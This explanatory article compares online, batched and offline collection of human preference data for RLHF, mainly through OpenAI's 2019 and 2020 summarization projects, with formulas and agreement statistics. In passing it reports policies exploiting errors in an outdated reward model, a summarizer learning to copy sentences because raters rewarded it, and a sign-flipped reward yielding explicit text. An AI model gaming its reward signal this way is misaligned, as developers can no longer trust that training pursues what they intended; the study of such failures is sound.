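# Online and batched collection of human preference data, and close contact between researchers and raters

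## What do online, batched and offline preference collection mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

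A team that uses RLHF has to decide whether to collect human comparisons of model outputs continuously while the model trains, in large batches between training runs, or once at the start. It also has to decide how closely its researchers work with the people who make the comparisons, here called raters. OpenAI changed both practices between its 2019 and 2020 text summarization projects, and credited the two changes together with better labels. The usual terms for the collection schedule, "online" and "offline", have several meanings in this literature, which still leads people to misdescribe what OpenAI did.

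### From one comparison to a trained model

In the later of the two projects, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). In one post, a woman is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry and give offence. She also worries about her bridal party. Summary A reports doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B reports only that she expects to "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but wrongly reports doubts about trying on dresses, while B is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair to show a hard case. For most pairs, they collected only one rater's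 choice.

Each such choice is one comparison. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model that has already practised on human-written summaries, with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts it to lower this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ (0 or 1) records which one the rater chose, so $y_i$ is the chosen summary and $y_{1-i}$ the rejected one. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a summary the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the rater picks the first summary. $D$ is the set of all comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it. If the two scores are equal,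 the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. The raters of the wedding post were closely split, so with all seven votes in the data, the loss would be lowest when A led by only about 0.29 points, which corresponds to a probability of four sevenths.

The language model in training is the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The full reward has a second term:

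$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the model from which the policy started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the term penalizes moving away from that starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, which subtracts about 0.23 points from the reward for a summary that the policy has become 100 times as likely to write. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the term is known as the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of summary and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

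### Why the schedule matters

That closeness matters because a reward model is trained on existing outputs but then has to score new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how labels come from one distribution of responses while optimization produces another, a gap known as distribution shift. Stronger optimization may carry the policy further towards styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the labelled data. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which raters compare outputs of a certain length, the policy drifts towards longer ones during training, and the comparisons no longer determine which policy is best.

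The KL penalty limits the gap by keeping the policy close to the original model. Another way to deal with the gap is to collect fresh labels, where raters compare outputs from the changed policy and the team refits the reward model to those comparisons. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives this reason for collecting labels during training. Without fresh labels, the policy can keep exploiting errors in an outdated reward model. There are three common schedules for collecting them.

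In fixed-dataset training, nothing new arrives after the start:

starting model writes outputs → raters compare them → researchers fit the reward model → policy trains against it → end

In batched collection, the same steps repeat, and the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains:

current models write outputs → raters compare a large batch → researchers refit the reward model on all labels so far → policy trains against it → new policy helps write the next batch → repeat

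In continuous collection, the steps overlap inside a single training run:

policy trains and writes outputs → raters compare them as they come → researchers' software refits the reward model → the same policy trains on → repeat until the run ends

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe an algorithm of each kind. They used groups of 64 prompts, with one comparison per prompt, and a large reward model in place of human raters. Their offline algorithm takes all its comparisons from the starting policy. Their periodic (batched) algorithm replaces the policy that writes the responses after every 400 groups, or 25,600 comparisons. Each time, it trains a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting point on everything collected so far. Their online algorithm slightly updates both the reward model and the policy after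 every 64 comparisons.

The difference between batched and continuous collection is one of degree. The 2019 team defined "fully online" collection as labeling in which every label concerns an up-to-date policy that has already learned from nearly all earlier labels, yet their own system refitted the reward model only 19 times after the first fit. At the slow end, Meta's team collected more than a million comparisons for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches, using better versions of the model to write the responses as they became available. The practical difference is that a continuous training run has to wait for people to provide labels, while a batched run has all its labels before it begins.

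### Three meanings of "online"

The terms "online" and "offline" are fairly clear in general reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines online learning as learning from one's own interaction with an environment in real time, and offline learning as learning from a static dataset with no further interaction. These definitions are harder to apply to RLHF because it is not obvious what counts as the environment. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model is learning offline if the environment is the rater, but online if the environment is the reward model. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no agreed definition. It reports that some researchers treat the rater as the environment, but it uses the reward model for simplicity.

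It helps to drop the word for a moment and ask about three separate properties.

One difference is authorship, meaning which model wrote the outputs that raters compare. A comparison is on-policy if it includes output from the current policy or a very recent version of it. *BPO* (2024) uses "online" more broadly, for any method that learns from the outputs of intermediate models, and reserves "on-policy" for methods that always use outputs of the policy being trained. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, people who buy preference data use "on-policy" even more loosely, for data that comes from the current family of models.

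Another property is the delay between a rater's choice and its effect on the reward model. Under continuous collection, a label can affect the run that produced the output, whereas under batched collection it has no effect until the reward model is next refit. Delay matters most for checking the quality of labels.

The last is fresh sampling, which means whether the policy generates new outputs while it trains. Most recent papers on "online versus offline" training are about this, and they need no new human labels. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same preference dataset for both sides. The online side fitted a model to the dataset and used it to score new outputs from the policy, while the offline side trained the policy directly on the outputs already in the dataset. In *Bridging Offline and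 Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied $s$, the number of training steps between updates of the copy of the model that generates the outputs. Training is online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, and they called values such as 5, 10 and 100 "semi-online". For open-ended instructions, one existing reward model supplied the scores throughout. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models for a social product, uses "semi-online" differently, to mean training on fixed conversation histories with newly generated final replies.

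Singhal and colleagues write that standard methods are online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences, because the policy keeps generating samples while the human choices usually come from one fixed distribution. The table sorts some of the work by property. It includes Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), whose team collected comparisons from its best RLHF policies, mixed them with the old ones and retrained. The team called this "iterated online RLHF" but acknowledged that its use of "online" was unconventional, since it trained a new model each round.

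| Work | Its own label | Who wrote the compared outputs | When labels reach the reward model | Fresh sampling in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, main summarization runs | online | mostly the current policy | during the same run | yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues | offline | people, starting models and successively newer policies | after each large batch | yes |
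| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, iterated runs | online | earlier models and the latest policies | after each round | yes |
| Tang and colleagues, online side | online | authors of an existing dataset | once, before training | yes |
| Tang and colleagues, offline side | offline | authors of an existing dataset | no separate reward model | no |

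OpenAI called its 2020 project "offline" because of the delay between collecting labels and training on them. It alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining on all the labels it had. The data were still partly on-policy, judged by which models wrote the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues list about 64,700 comparisons for their final reward model, and roughly 23% of them include a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The share rises to about 37% when it also counts summaries that a reward model had picked as the best of several samples. The reinforcement learning itself was not offline in Tang and colleagues' sense, even though the reward model was frozen, because the policy wrote a million new summaries in each main training run. The reward model scored these without any rater reading them.

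In 2020, OpenAI switched from continuous online collection to collecting in batches, many of which contained summaries from its newer models.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, correctly describes the 2020 loop of new outputs, new labels and retraining, but calls it "Iterated-RLHF or Online-RLHF". That label is defensible if "online" refers to which model wrote the outputs, but a reader could easily take it to refer to delay and get the history backwards. OpenAI's own use of "offline" also changed. In 2019 OpenAI used it for a reward model trained only on outputs of the original language model, and in 2020 for a process that kept adding outputs from new models.

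### Contact with raters is a separate choice

Stiennon and colleagues list two changes from the 2019 project, a move to batches and a "hands-on relationship" with raters that included detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Either change can be made without the other. A team could collect data continuously while working closely with its raters, or buy large batches from a company without ever speaking to them. Because OpenAI changed both at once, a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate their effects.

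Still, a slower schedule makes close contact easier. In a continuous run, labels flow into the reward model while the policy is training, so any check on a rater has to finish before the next refit. The 2019 team found that by the time it had identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have trained the reward model. With a batch, researchers can label a sample themselves, compare their choices with the raters', talk through the disagreements and correct the instructions before any model trains on the result. When the 2019 team proposed batches, it argued that longer delays would simplify quality control.

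Time for discussion matters more as models improve, because the choices get harder. In the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs that raters found about equally good rose sharply from batch to batch, as stronger models wrote the responses. A pair like the two wedding summaries takes some discussion, and the team has to decide how raters should handle it.

Collecting data in batches gives researchers a chance to talk with raters, but doesn't ensure that they do. Lambert describes contracts under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks and acts as the intermediary between researchers and raters, who may have no direct contact with each other.

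## What went wrong when OpenAI collected preferences continuously in 2019?

OpenAI's 2019 project collected preferences continuously through an outside vendor, which recruited the raters and checked their work. Eight researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, and raters chose the most cheerful continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and summarizing news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset.

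The two style tasks went well. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original GPT-2's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for description. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons per dataset, and the trained model mostly copied sentences from the source text, producing summaries that the raters liked very much but the researchers did not.

### How a training run worked

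For each comparison, the policy wrote four outputs for the same text. The team's software sent them to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and one of Scale's freelance raters picked the best. An answer typically took about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the project. With four outputs, the reward model has to predict one pick out of four:

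$$P(\text{rater picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

If all four scores are equal, each output has a 25% chance. If one output scores 2 points higher than each of the other three, its chance is 71%.

The policy generated 2 million outputs during a run, or about 33 for every human label in the largest summarization runs. To make sure labeling kept pace with training, the team scheduled how many labels it needed before each point in the run. If there were too few, training paused until more arrived. The software also kept at least 1,000 comparisons waiting with Scale so that raters did not run out of work. The team fit the reward model once and refit it 19 times, an average of one fit per 3,000 labels and 100,000 policy outputs.

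With this design, raters had to work quickly, since slow ones could hold up the whole run. The team accepted this constraint because it initially believed online collection would be crucial.

### The test of online against offline collection

The team tested that belief by training a second summarization model on each dataset, also with 60,000 labels, but with every comparison drawn from the original GPT-2. It then took 1,024 texts per dataset, had both models summarize each one, and asked three raters to choose. The summary with the majority won. The team used the same procedure to compare the online model with several others:

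| Online model with 60,000 labels against | Reddit TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| offline model with 60,000 labels | 64%–36% | 65%–35% |
| online model with 30,000 labels | 40%–60% | 62%–38% |
| online model with 15,000 labels | 79%–21% | 47%–53% |
| model that learned from human summaries, then from 60,000 labels | 80%–20% | 74%–26% |
| human-written summaries | 96%–4% | 84%–16% |
| first three sentences of the text | 45%–55% | 40%–60% |

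Online collection did better on both datasets. For Reddit, however, the introduction to the team's paper gives the online model's share as 71%, while the results table gives 64%. Both figures favour online collection, but the size of its lead is uncertain by several points.

On the style tasks, the schedule made no clear difference. With 5,000 labels each, the offline and online models split the votes 50–50 for cheerfulness and 48–52 for description. One plausible reason for the contrast with summarization is that the summarization policy learned to copy from the source, which the original GPT-2 rarely did. Only about 4% of the original model's sentences on Reddit posts, and 8% on news articles, appeared word for word in the source. Offline raters therefore saw few copied summaries, and the offline reward model had little data for telling good ones from bad ones. Online raters saw more of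 them as training continued.

The main reason to doubt the win is chance in training. Two runs with the same settings can produce quite different models, and the team could not afford to repeat runs that needed tens of thousands of human labels. Chance in the choice of texts matters less, because with 1,024 texts it moves a percentage by only about 1.5 points. The team raised the concern about training when discussing ROUGE, an automatic score that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The online model averaged 28.7 on news articles and the offline model 25.6, but the team warns in a footnote that this gap may be "largely noise". On Reddit the two scored almost the same, 11.2 and 11.1.

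The human votes should also be read with caution. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost the vote 40–60 to the model trained on half as many. More labels should not make a model worse, so differences between training runs can probably shift a vote by about 10 points. The online model finished 14 or 15 points above an even split. That result appeared on both datasets, which makes it more credible, but it still rests on very few training runs.

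Later work with OpenAI's released code has not settled the question. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) closely reproduced the learning curves for the style tasks, using substitute datasets because part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost. It did not cover summarization, the only kind of task where the collection schedule seemed to matter.

### What the model learned to do

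The trained model copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. The team called its models "smart copiers" because they varied which sentences they copied. Summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". The reward model may have contributed little to this difference, since the original GPT-2 also skipped preambles.

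Copying had one real advantage, accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the source did not support. The copying model's summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with only 6 of each for the original GPT-2. A model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 Reddit posts and 19 news articles. It paraphrased, but it often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements.

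The raters' instructions also favored copying. OpenAI asked raters to look for a useful, accurate summary that made sense on its own, and to mark down information that was not in the text. The instructions contained no warning against copying. Early in a run, a rater comparing four summaries from a small, unreliable model would therefore often have been right to choose the copied one. The policy learned from those choices and copied more.

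That accounts for much of the copying, but not for the raters' preference for the model over human writers, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary, by 97% to 3% on Reddit and 89% to 11% on news. The researchers disagreed, and found the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought raters wanted to work fast and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI worded as "if the summary copies, then select it". Spotting a copied sentence is much quicker than checking a paraphrase against a whole article.

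This explanation fits the votes but is only inferred from them, and some of the raters' choices are easy to defend. One randomly chosen Reddit post is a musician's long reflection on why a singer's work is so moving. The human summary reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model's summary copies four sentences from the post almost word for word, but it is much more informative. For news articles, OpenAI's later work weakens the case against the raters. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that their raters, too, preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary. When the researchers checked these ratings by hand, they generally agreed with them. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post on the 2020 project, describes the 2019 problem more mildly, as raters often giving high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average.

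How much a model copied did not depend on the labels alone. The team also trained a version that learned first from human summaries and then from 60,000 comparisons. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and it had the best ROUGE scores of the team's models. But its summaries were accurate for only 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles, and raters preferred the copying model by 80% to 20% on Reddit. Raters who cared only about accuracy might well have made the same choice.

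### How bad labels got past the checks

Scale ran the quality control. It first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labelled many of the original GPT-2's outputs. Scale took the comparisons on which several of them agreed and mixed these into the freelancers' work as test questions. It kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and removed those who did badly.

A running estimate takes time to become reliable, and summarization made it take longer. A summary could be inaccurate, ungrammatical, repetitive or incomplete, and often all four candidates had some fault. Honest people weighed these faults differently. Even the researchers found it hard to be consistent, and two of them chose the same summary only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

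Suppose a researcher checks 20 of a rater's choices. If the rater agrees with researchers as often as researchers agree with each other, about 12 will match. At 38% agreement, one of the team's estimates for Scale's raters on Reddit summaries, about 8 will match. Either count typically varies by about 2 by chance, so it is hard to tell the two raters apart with so few questions. Scale's test questions were probably easier, because trusted raters had agreed on them, but chance would still affect the results of a short test.

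OpenAI received a careless rater's labels within about half an hour and could use them in the next refit. If Scale later identified the rater, OpenAI could leave those labels out of the following refit, but by then the policy had already changed, and so had the outputs that other raters were comparing. The team reported that it often noticed drops in label quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

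Another weakness of the test questions was that they came from the original GPT-2, while the real work came from a policy that kept changing. At the start of a run, raters could not tell the two apart. Once the policy had started copying, an attentive rater could, and might answer the test questions carefully while rushing through the rest. Even if no rater did this, the test questions no longer covered the kind of summary that raters were mostly judging.

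The tests also measured whether freelancers agreed with Scale's trusted raters, rather than with OpenAI. If the trusted raters also favoured copying, freelancers who did the same would have passed. Scale sometimes checked quality against a small number of labels from the researchers.

The team didn't measure how often raters agreed with researchers until it had collected the labels. Two researchers then answered 100 comparisons that five raters had each answered. For Reddit summaries, the paper's main text says raters agreed with researchers 46% of the time. The appendix table puts that agreement at 38%, give or take 5 points, and lists 46% as how often raters agreed with each other. The main text's figure may come from the wrong row of the table. Both figures are well above chance and well below the rate at which researchers agreed with each other, which was about 60%.

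If the table is right, raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they shared a shortcut. This pattern did not appear on the cheerfulness task, where raters agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38%. The margins of error are wide, and all 100 comparisons came from the original GPT-2, so they cannot show whether label quality fell as the policy changed.

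Rater drift was more directly evident in an earlier version of the system, which asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10. The scores tended to shift during training as raters got used to what the changing policy wrote. Two good raters could also use the scale differently, and a rater who gave mostly 7s and 8s could sometimes get past the filter. Asking raters to pick the best of four outputs avoided much of this, because they did not have to hold a fixed standard from one week to the next.

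### Debugging, and a bug that ran overnight

Continuous collection also slowed both software development and experiments because it made bugs hard to find. Labeling, reward model training and policy training ran together in one distributed system, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. Often engineers could find the bug only by temporarily switching to offline work, for example by training a reward model by itself.

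One bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what raters liked least. Reversing the full reward would usually produce gibberish, because it turns the KL penalty into a reward for moving away from natural text. But this bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, so the two reversals cancelled out and the policy kept writing fluent English. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

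A coding error like this could happen under any schedule. Continuous collection offers the best chance of catching such a failure early, because people look at the policy's outputs while it trains, but the raters had no way to act on what they saw. The team suggested something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any rater halt a training run that had plainly gone wrong.

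### Why the team blamed the schedule that had won

The 2019 team wrote that online collection was necessary for its best summarization results, but also that poor data quality limited those results and that collecting data online had made the quality worse.

The test showed which model the raters preferred, which is compatible with the team's complaint that pleasing the raters was the wrong target. Fresh comparisons help a reward model predict raters' preferences as the policy changes. If raters prefer copied sentences, a more accurate reward model will train the policy to be better at copying. In *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on both projects, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raised a related worry about the 2020 results, that people who supplied the training labels will naturally favour a model trained on them. The worry applies at least as much to 2019, when the evaluation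 used the same instructions as training and raters from the same source.

The team's second conclusion, that fast turnaround harms raters' judgment, has weaker support than its first. The team never compared labels from hurried and unhurried raters. It had expected to need online collection, so it imposed the same fast turnaround on the offline experiments. Its test therefore provides evidence only about which model's outputs raters should compare. The evidence that speed does harm is the team's experience of running the system, where it kept finding bad labels too late. That experience has some weight, but the team did not measure how much of the harm came from the schedule and how much from thin instructions or distance from the raters.

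Label quality may not have been the only limit. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes how the writer Gwern Branwen adapted OpenAI's released code to generate music and poetry. Branwen was also the rater, so the rater and the researcher could not disagree about what was good. After about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of rating and retraining, the tuned model's music won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. Branwen mainly suspected too few ratings. A small model on an unusual task is not close to OpenAI's case, but the result suggests that preference training can fail even when the rater judges exactly as the researcher would.

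The team's remedy was to collect labels in batches, starting with the original model's outputs. Later batches would still show raters recent outputs, which had worked better in the test, but the team would no longer need labels within 30 minutes. Researchers could also debug the reward model separately and refit it from scratch each time, since there would never be enough human labels for this to take much compute. Batches would also allow active learning, in which researchers choose the outputs whose labels are likely to improve the reward model most.

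None of this had been tried on summarization. The 2019 test compared continuous collection with no fresh labels, and batched collection falls between the two. The best evidence that batching would not hurt performance much came from Jiwei Li and colleagues, who found in 2016 that online and batched training performed about equally well in a simulated dialogue task.

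## What did OpenAI change in 2020?

In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI collected human preference data in large batches instead of continuously. Its researchers also took over most of the training and checking of raters, which Scale had done the year before. Stiennon and colleagues first defined the task, which was to train a model to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". This definition made the researchers the authority on quality, but they could not make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves, so they hired people to judge summaries as the researchers would.

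OpenAI's team measured label quality mainly by how often raters agreed with researchers. It thought this suited summaries because judging them is fairly straightforward. When people disagree about how a model should behave, the team warned, researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard, and developers should hire raters from the groups the model will affect.

### Drafting the instructions

The researchers first made many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same task and talked through the disagreements. They drafted instructions for a larger group only after that.

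The instructions explained Reddit and its slang, and included an example of a labelled comparison. Raters had to consider six qualities, in roughly this order of weight: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is short, and keeps the post's style. In the wedding-dress example, this order would favour the summary with better coverage, yet the raters were closely split. OpenAI told raters that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback.

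In a second task, raters scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers first scored a small set themselves to find points of confusion. They then wrote the instructions and had a few raters try the task to catch remaining problems before a larger group started. They also added a list of frequently asked questions, based on the first raters' questions. A summary could score at most 5 for accuracy if it contained any statement, however small, that was not in the post. For news articles, the team told raters to care less about smooth sentences, because the human-written news summaries had started out as bullet points.

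Stiennon and colleagues report that their procedures became stricter during the project, but not how many versions the instructions went through or how quickly corrections reached the raters. Each reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, so early labels made under looser checks stayed in the training data to the end.

### Hiring and training the raters

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Lionbridge and Scale. Scale still supplied some of the raters, but the researchers now trained them and dealt with them directly. OpenAI paid the contractors by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, although the team did set a minimum speed.

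New raters started with paid training on a shared set of summary comparisons. For some, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, but did not publish either threshold. It then kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. In a voluntary survey of 21 raters, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had a university degree.

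A few people did much of the work. When Hugging Face reproduced the 2020 project in 2024, it counted 92,858 comparisons in the training part of the released data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), which used the same data to train reward models for individual raters, found that each of the five busiest had made at least 5,373 comparisons. Those five supplied at least about 29% of the total, whereas an equal split among 80 raters would have given each about 1,160 comparisons. Close contact with raters is more practical when a few of them do this much of the labeling, but their personal habits also strongly influence the reward model.

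### Reading the summary before the post

Raters worked on a website that OpenAI built for the project. Each rater had a profile, so the team could send different comparisons to different people. Raters could also use the site to explain a choice or raise a concern about a question.

For each comparison, the rater first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. OpenAI called these notes "naive interpretations". At this stage the rater, like the summary's intended reader, had not seen the post. People who have read a post easily fill in whatever a summary leaves unclear.

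One record in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released shows how this worked. In the post, a driver asks about Dutch law after a collision with a speeding car. A policy trained with reinforcement learning wrote a summary that mentions "2-3m damage to my car" and "driving way faster than usual". Before reading the post, the rater wrote "Was the accident caused by driving fast", because the summary does not make clear who was speeding. Anyone who had read the post would know it was the other driver, and might also have missed that the "2-3m" was the distance the car slid across the road. The rater's note on the human-written summary was "Unclear what happened", but after reading the post, the rater preferred that summary.

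This step probably also made the copying shortcut of 2019 less tempting, because raters had to work out what each summary meant before seeing the text it might have copied. The team found the notes helpful for evaluating summaries but did not publish a test comparing labels made with and without them. Raters could edit their notes after reading the post, so the released notes are not always first impressions.

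The rater then gave both a choice and a degree of confidence on a single nine-point scale. In the Dutch example, the rater marked 8 in favour of the second summary. The scale is easy to misread. Hugging Face's team was surprised that its largest reward model predicted raters' choices well at "very low" confidence, with 79.5% accuracy at 1, compared with 76.5% at 9. Accuracy was lowest near the middle, at 58.9% for 4 and 58.1% for 6, and there were no results for 5. The pattern makes sense if 1 means the rater was sure of the first summary, 9 means the rater was sure of the second, and 5 means no preference. On that reading, raters' confidence is informative, because the reward model predicted their confident choices much more accurately.

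### Feedback between batches

Most comparisons went to only one rater, but other raters also answered 10% to 20% of each rater's questions. After a batch, the team could see how often each rater agreed with the others and could show raters the cases where they had differed. Someone who made 1,000 comparisons would have answered 100 to 200 shared questions. If their true agreement rate were about 72%, the team could estimate it with a standard error of 3 to 4.5 points, compared with about 10 points for a 20-question test. The team called these statistics "crude measures of quality", partly because a rater can disagree with the others and still be right.

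The researchers also occasionally labelled some of the comparisons themselves and measured how often each rater agreed with them. They used the results to set a confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater's choices to match theirs 80% of the time. They counted only choices above the threshold when deciding which of several trained reward models to keep.

Raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room and discuss difficult comparisons there with each other. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes had one-on-one video calls with raters about points of disagreement. This contact can correct a misunderstanding before a rater repeats it hundreds of times, but it also makes raters less independent. If several raters settle on a rule in the chat room, they will agree more often even if the rule is bad, so comparing their labels with the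 researchers' own was a more important check than measuring agreement among raters.

In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist pointed out that people who ran labeling projects already knew to keep close relationships with annotators and write clear guidelines, and that other researchers used crowdsourcing sites because they lacked time and money. Labeling OpenAI's training set took thousands of rater hours and a lot of researcher time, and the team had no budget left to collect an equally large set of good human-written summaries for comparison.

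Raters seem to have liked this way of working. In OpenAI's next large project of this kind, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), 19 raters answered a survey and said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were. The survey did not test whether contact with researchers improved the raters' labels.

### How often raters agreed with researchers

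Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether two people preferred the same summary, regardless of how confident each person was. They left out cases where either person had no preference. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The margins below, where the team reported them, are one standard error.

| Who agreed | On which comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
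| Two researchers | the same kind | 73% ± 4% |
| Rater and researcher | all reward model training data, estimated | 73% ± 3% |
| Two raters | reward model training data | 72% |
| One rater and a researcher | training data with enough shared labels | 72% |
| Majority of three raters and a researcher | the same data | 77% |
| Rater and researcher | final evaluation of the Reddit models | 73% ± 3% |

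The supervised model in the table had learned only to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI used its summaries for the main comparison because the researchers had labelled more of them than of anything else. A rater's choice probably predicted a researcher's choice about as well as another researcher's would have. Raters agreed with researchers 4 points more often than researchers agreed with each other, but the standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points.

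The 2019 percentages need adjusting before anyone can compare them with these, because raters then chose among four summaries and would have agreed 25% of the time by chance. A simple correction is

$$\text{agreement above chance} = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

where $a$ is the measured agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from random choices. The result is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement. For two researchers, it was 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. For a rater and a researcher, it rose from somewhere between 0.17 and 0.28, depending on which of the two published 2019 figures is right, to 0.54. The summaries came from different models in the two years, and leaving out cases with no preference probably raised the 2020 figures. But easier comparisons should have helped the researchers agree with each other too, and they did not. The raters themselves had therefore probably become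 much better at predicting what the researchers would choose.

The 2020 raters also agreed with researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, so their agreement rates show no sign of a shared shortcut like the one suspected in 2019.

The results of majority voting among three raters support the same conclusion. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer, and that each person finds it independently with probability $p$. Two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 72% when $p$ is about 0.83. A majority of three is then right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or about 0.92, and should agree with an equally reliable researcher about 78% of the time. The measured figure was 77%. If the raters had shared a strong bias that the researchers did not, voting would have helped less. Real comparisons differ in difficulty, so the close match may be partly luck, but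 it suggests that most of the raters' errors were individual and would average out over a large dataset. OpenAI still preferred to have its raters label more comparisons rather than vote on the same ones.

Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries that the same reinforcement-learned policy had written with a lot of randomness, and even researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of those. When the researchers had discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some disagreements clearly come from overlooked details that a conversation can bring up, but people who talk a case over also tend to settle on one answer. The team does not report whether the discussions raised agreement on later comparisons.

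Once the raters had passed this screening, leaving out those who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training it than high-confidence ones, but the team still got better results with them than without them. Noisy labels from people who roughly understand the task seem worth keeping.

### Checking whether standards drifted

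Over many batches, raters may slowly change what they reward, and new raters may bring different standards. So if raters start to like a model's summaries more, the cause may be a better model or a change in the raters.

To distinguish changes in the raters from improvements in the models, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries from the supervised model with human-written ones in most batches. Neither source improves between batches, so if raters start to prefer one more often, the change must come from the raters. They found that the preference rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but did not publish the rates.

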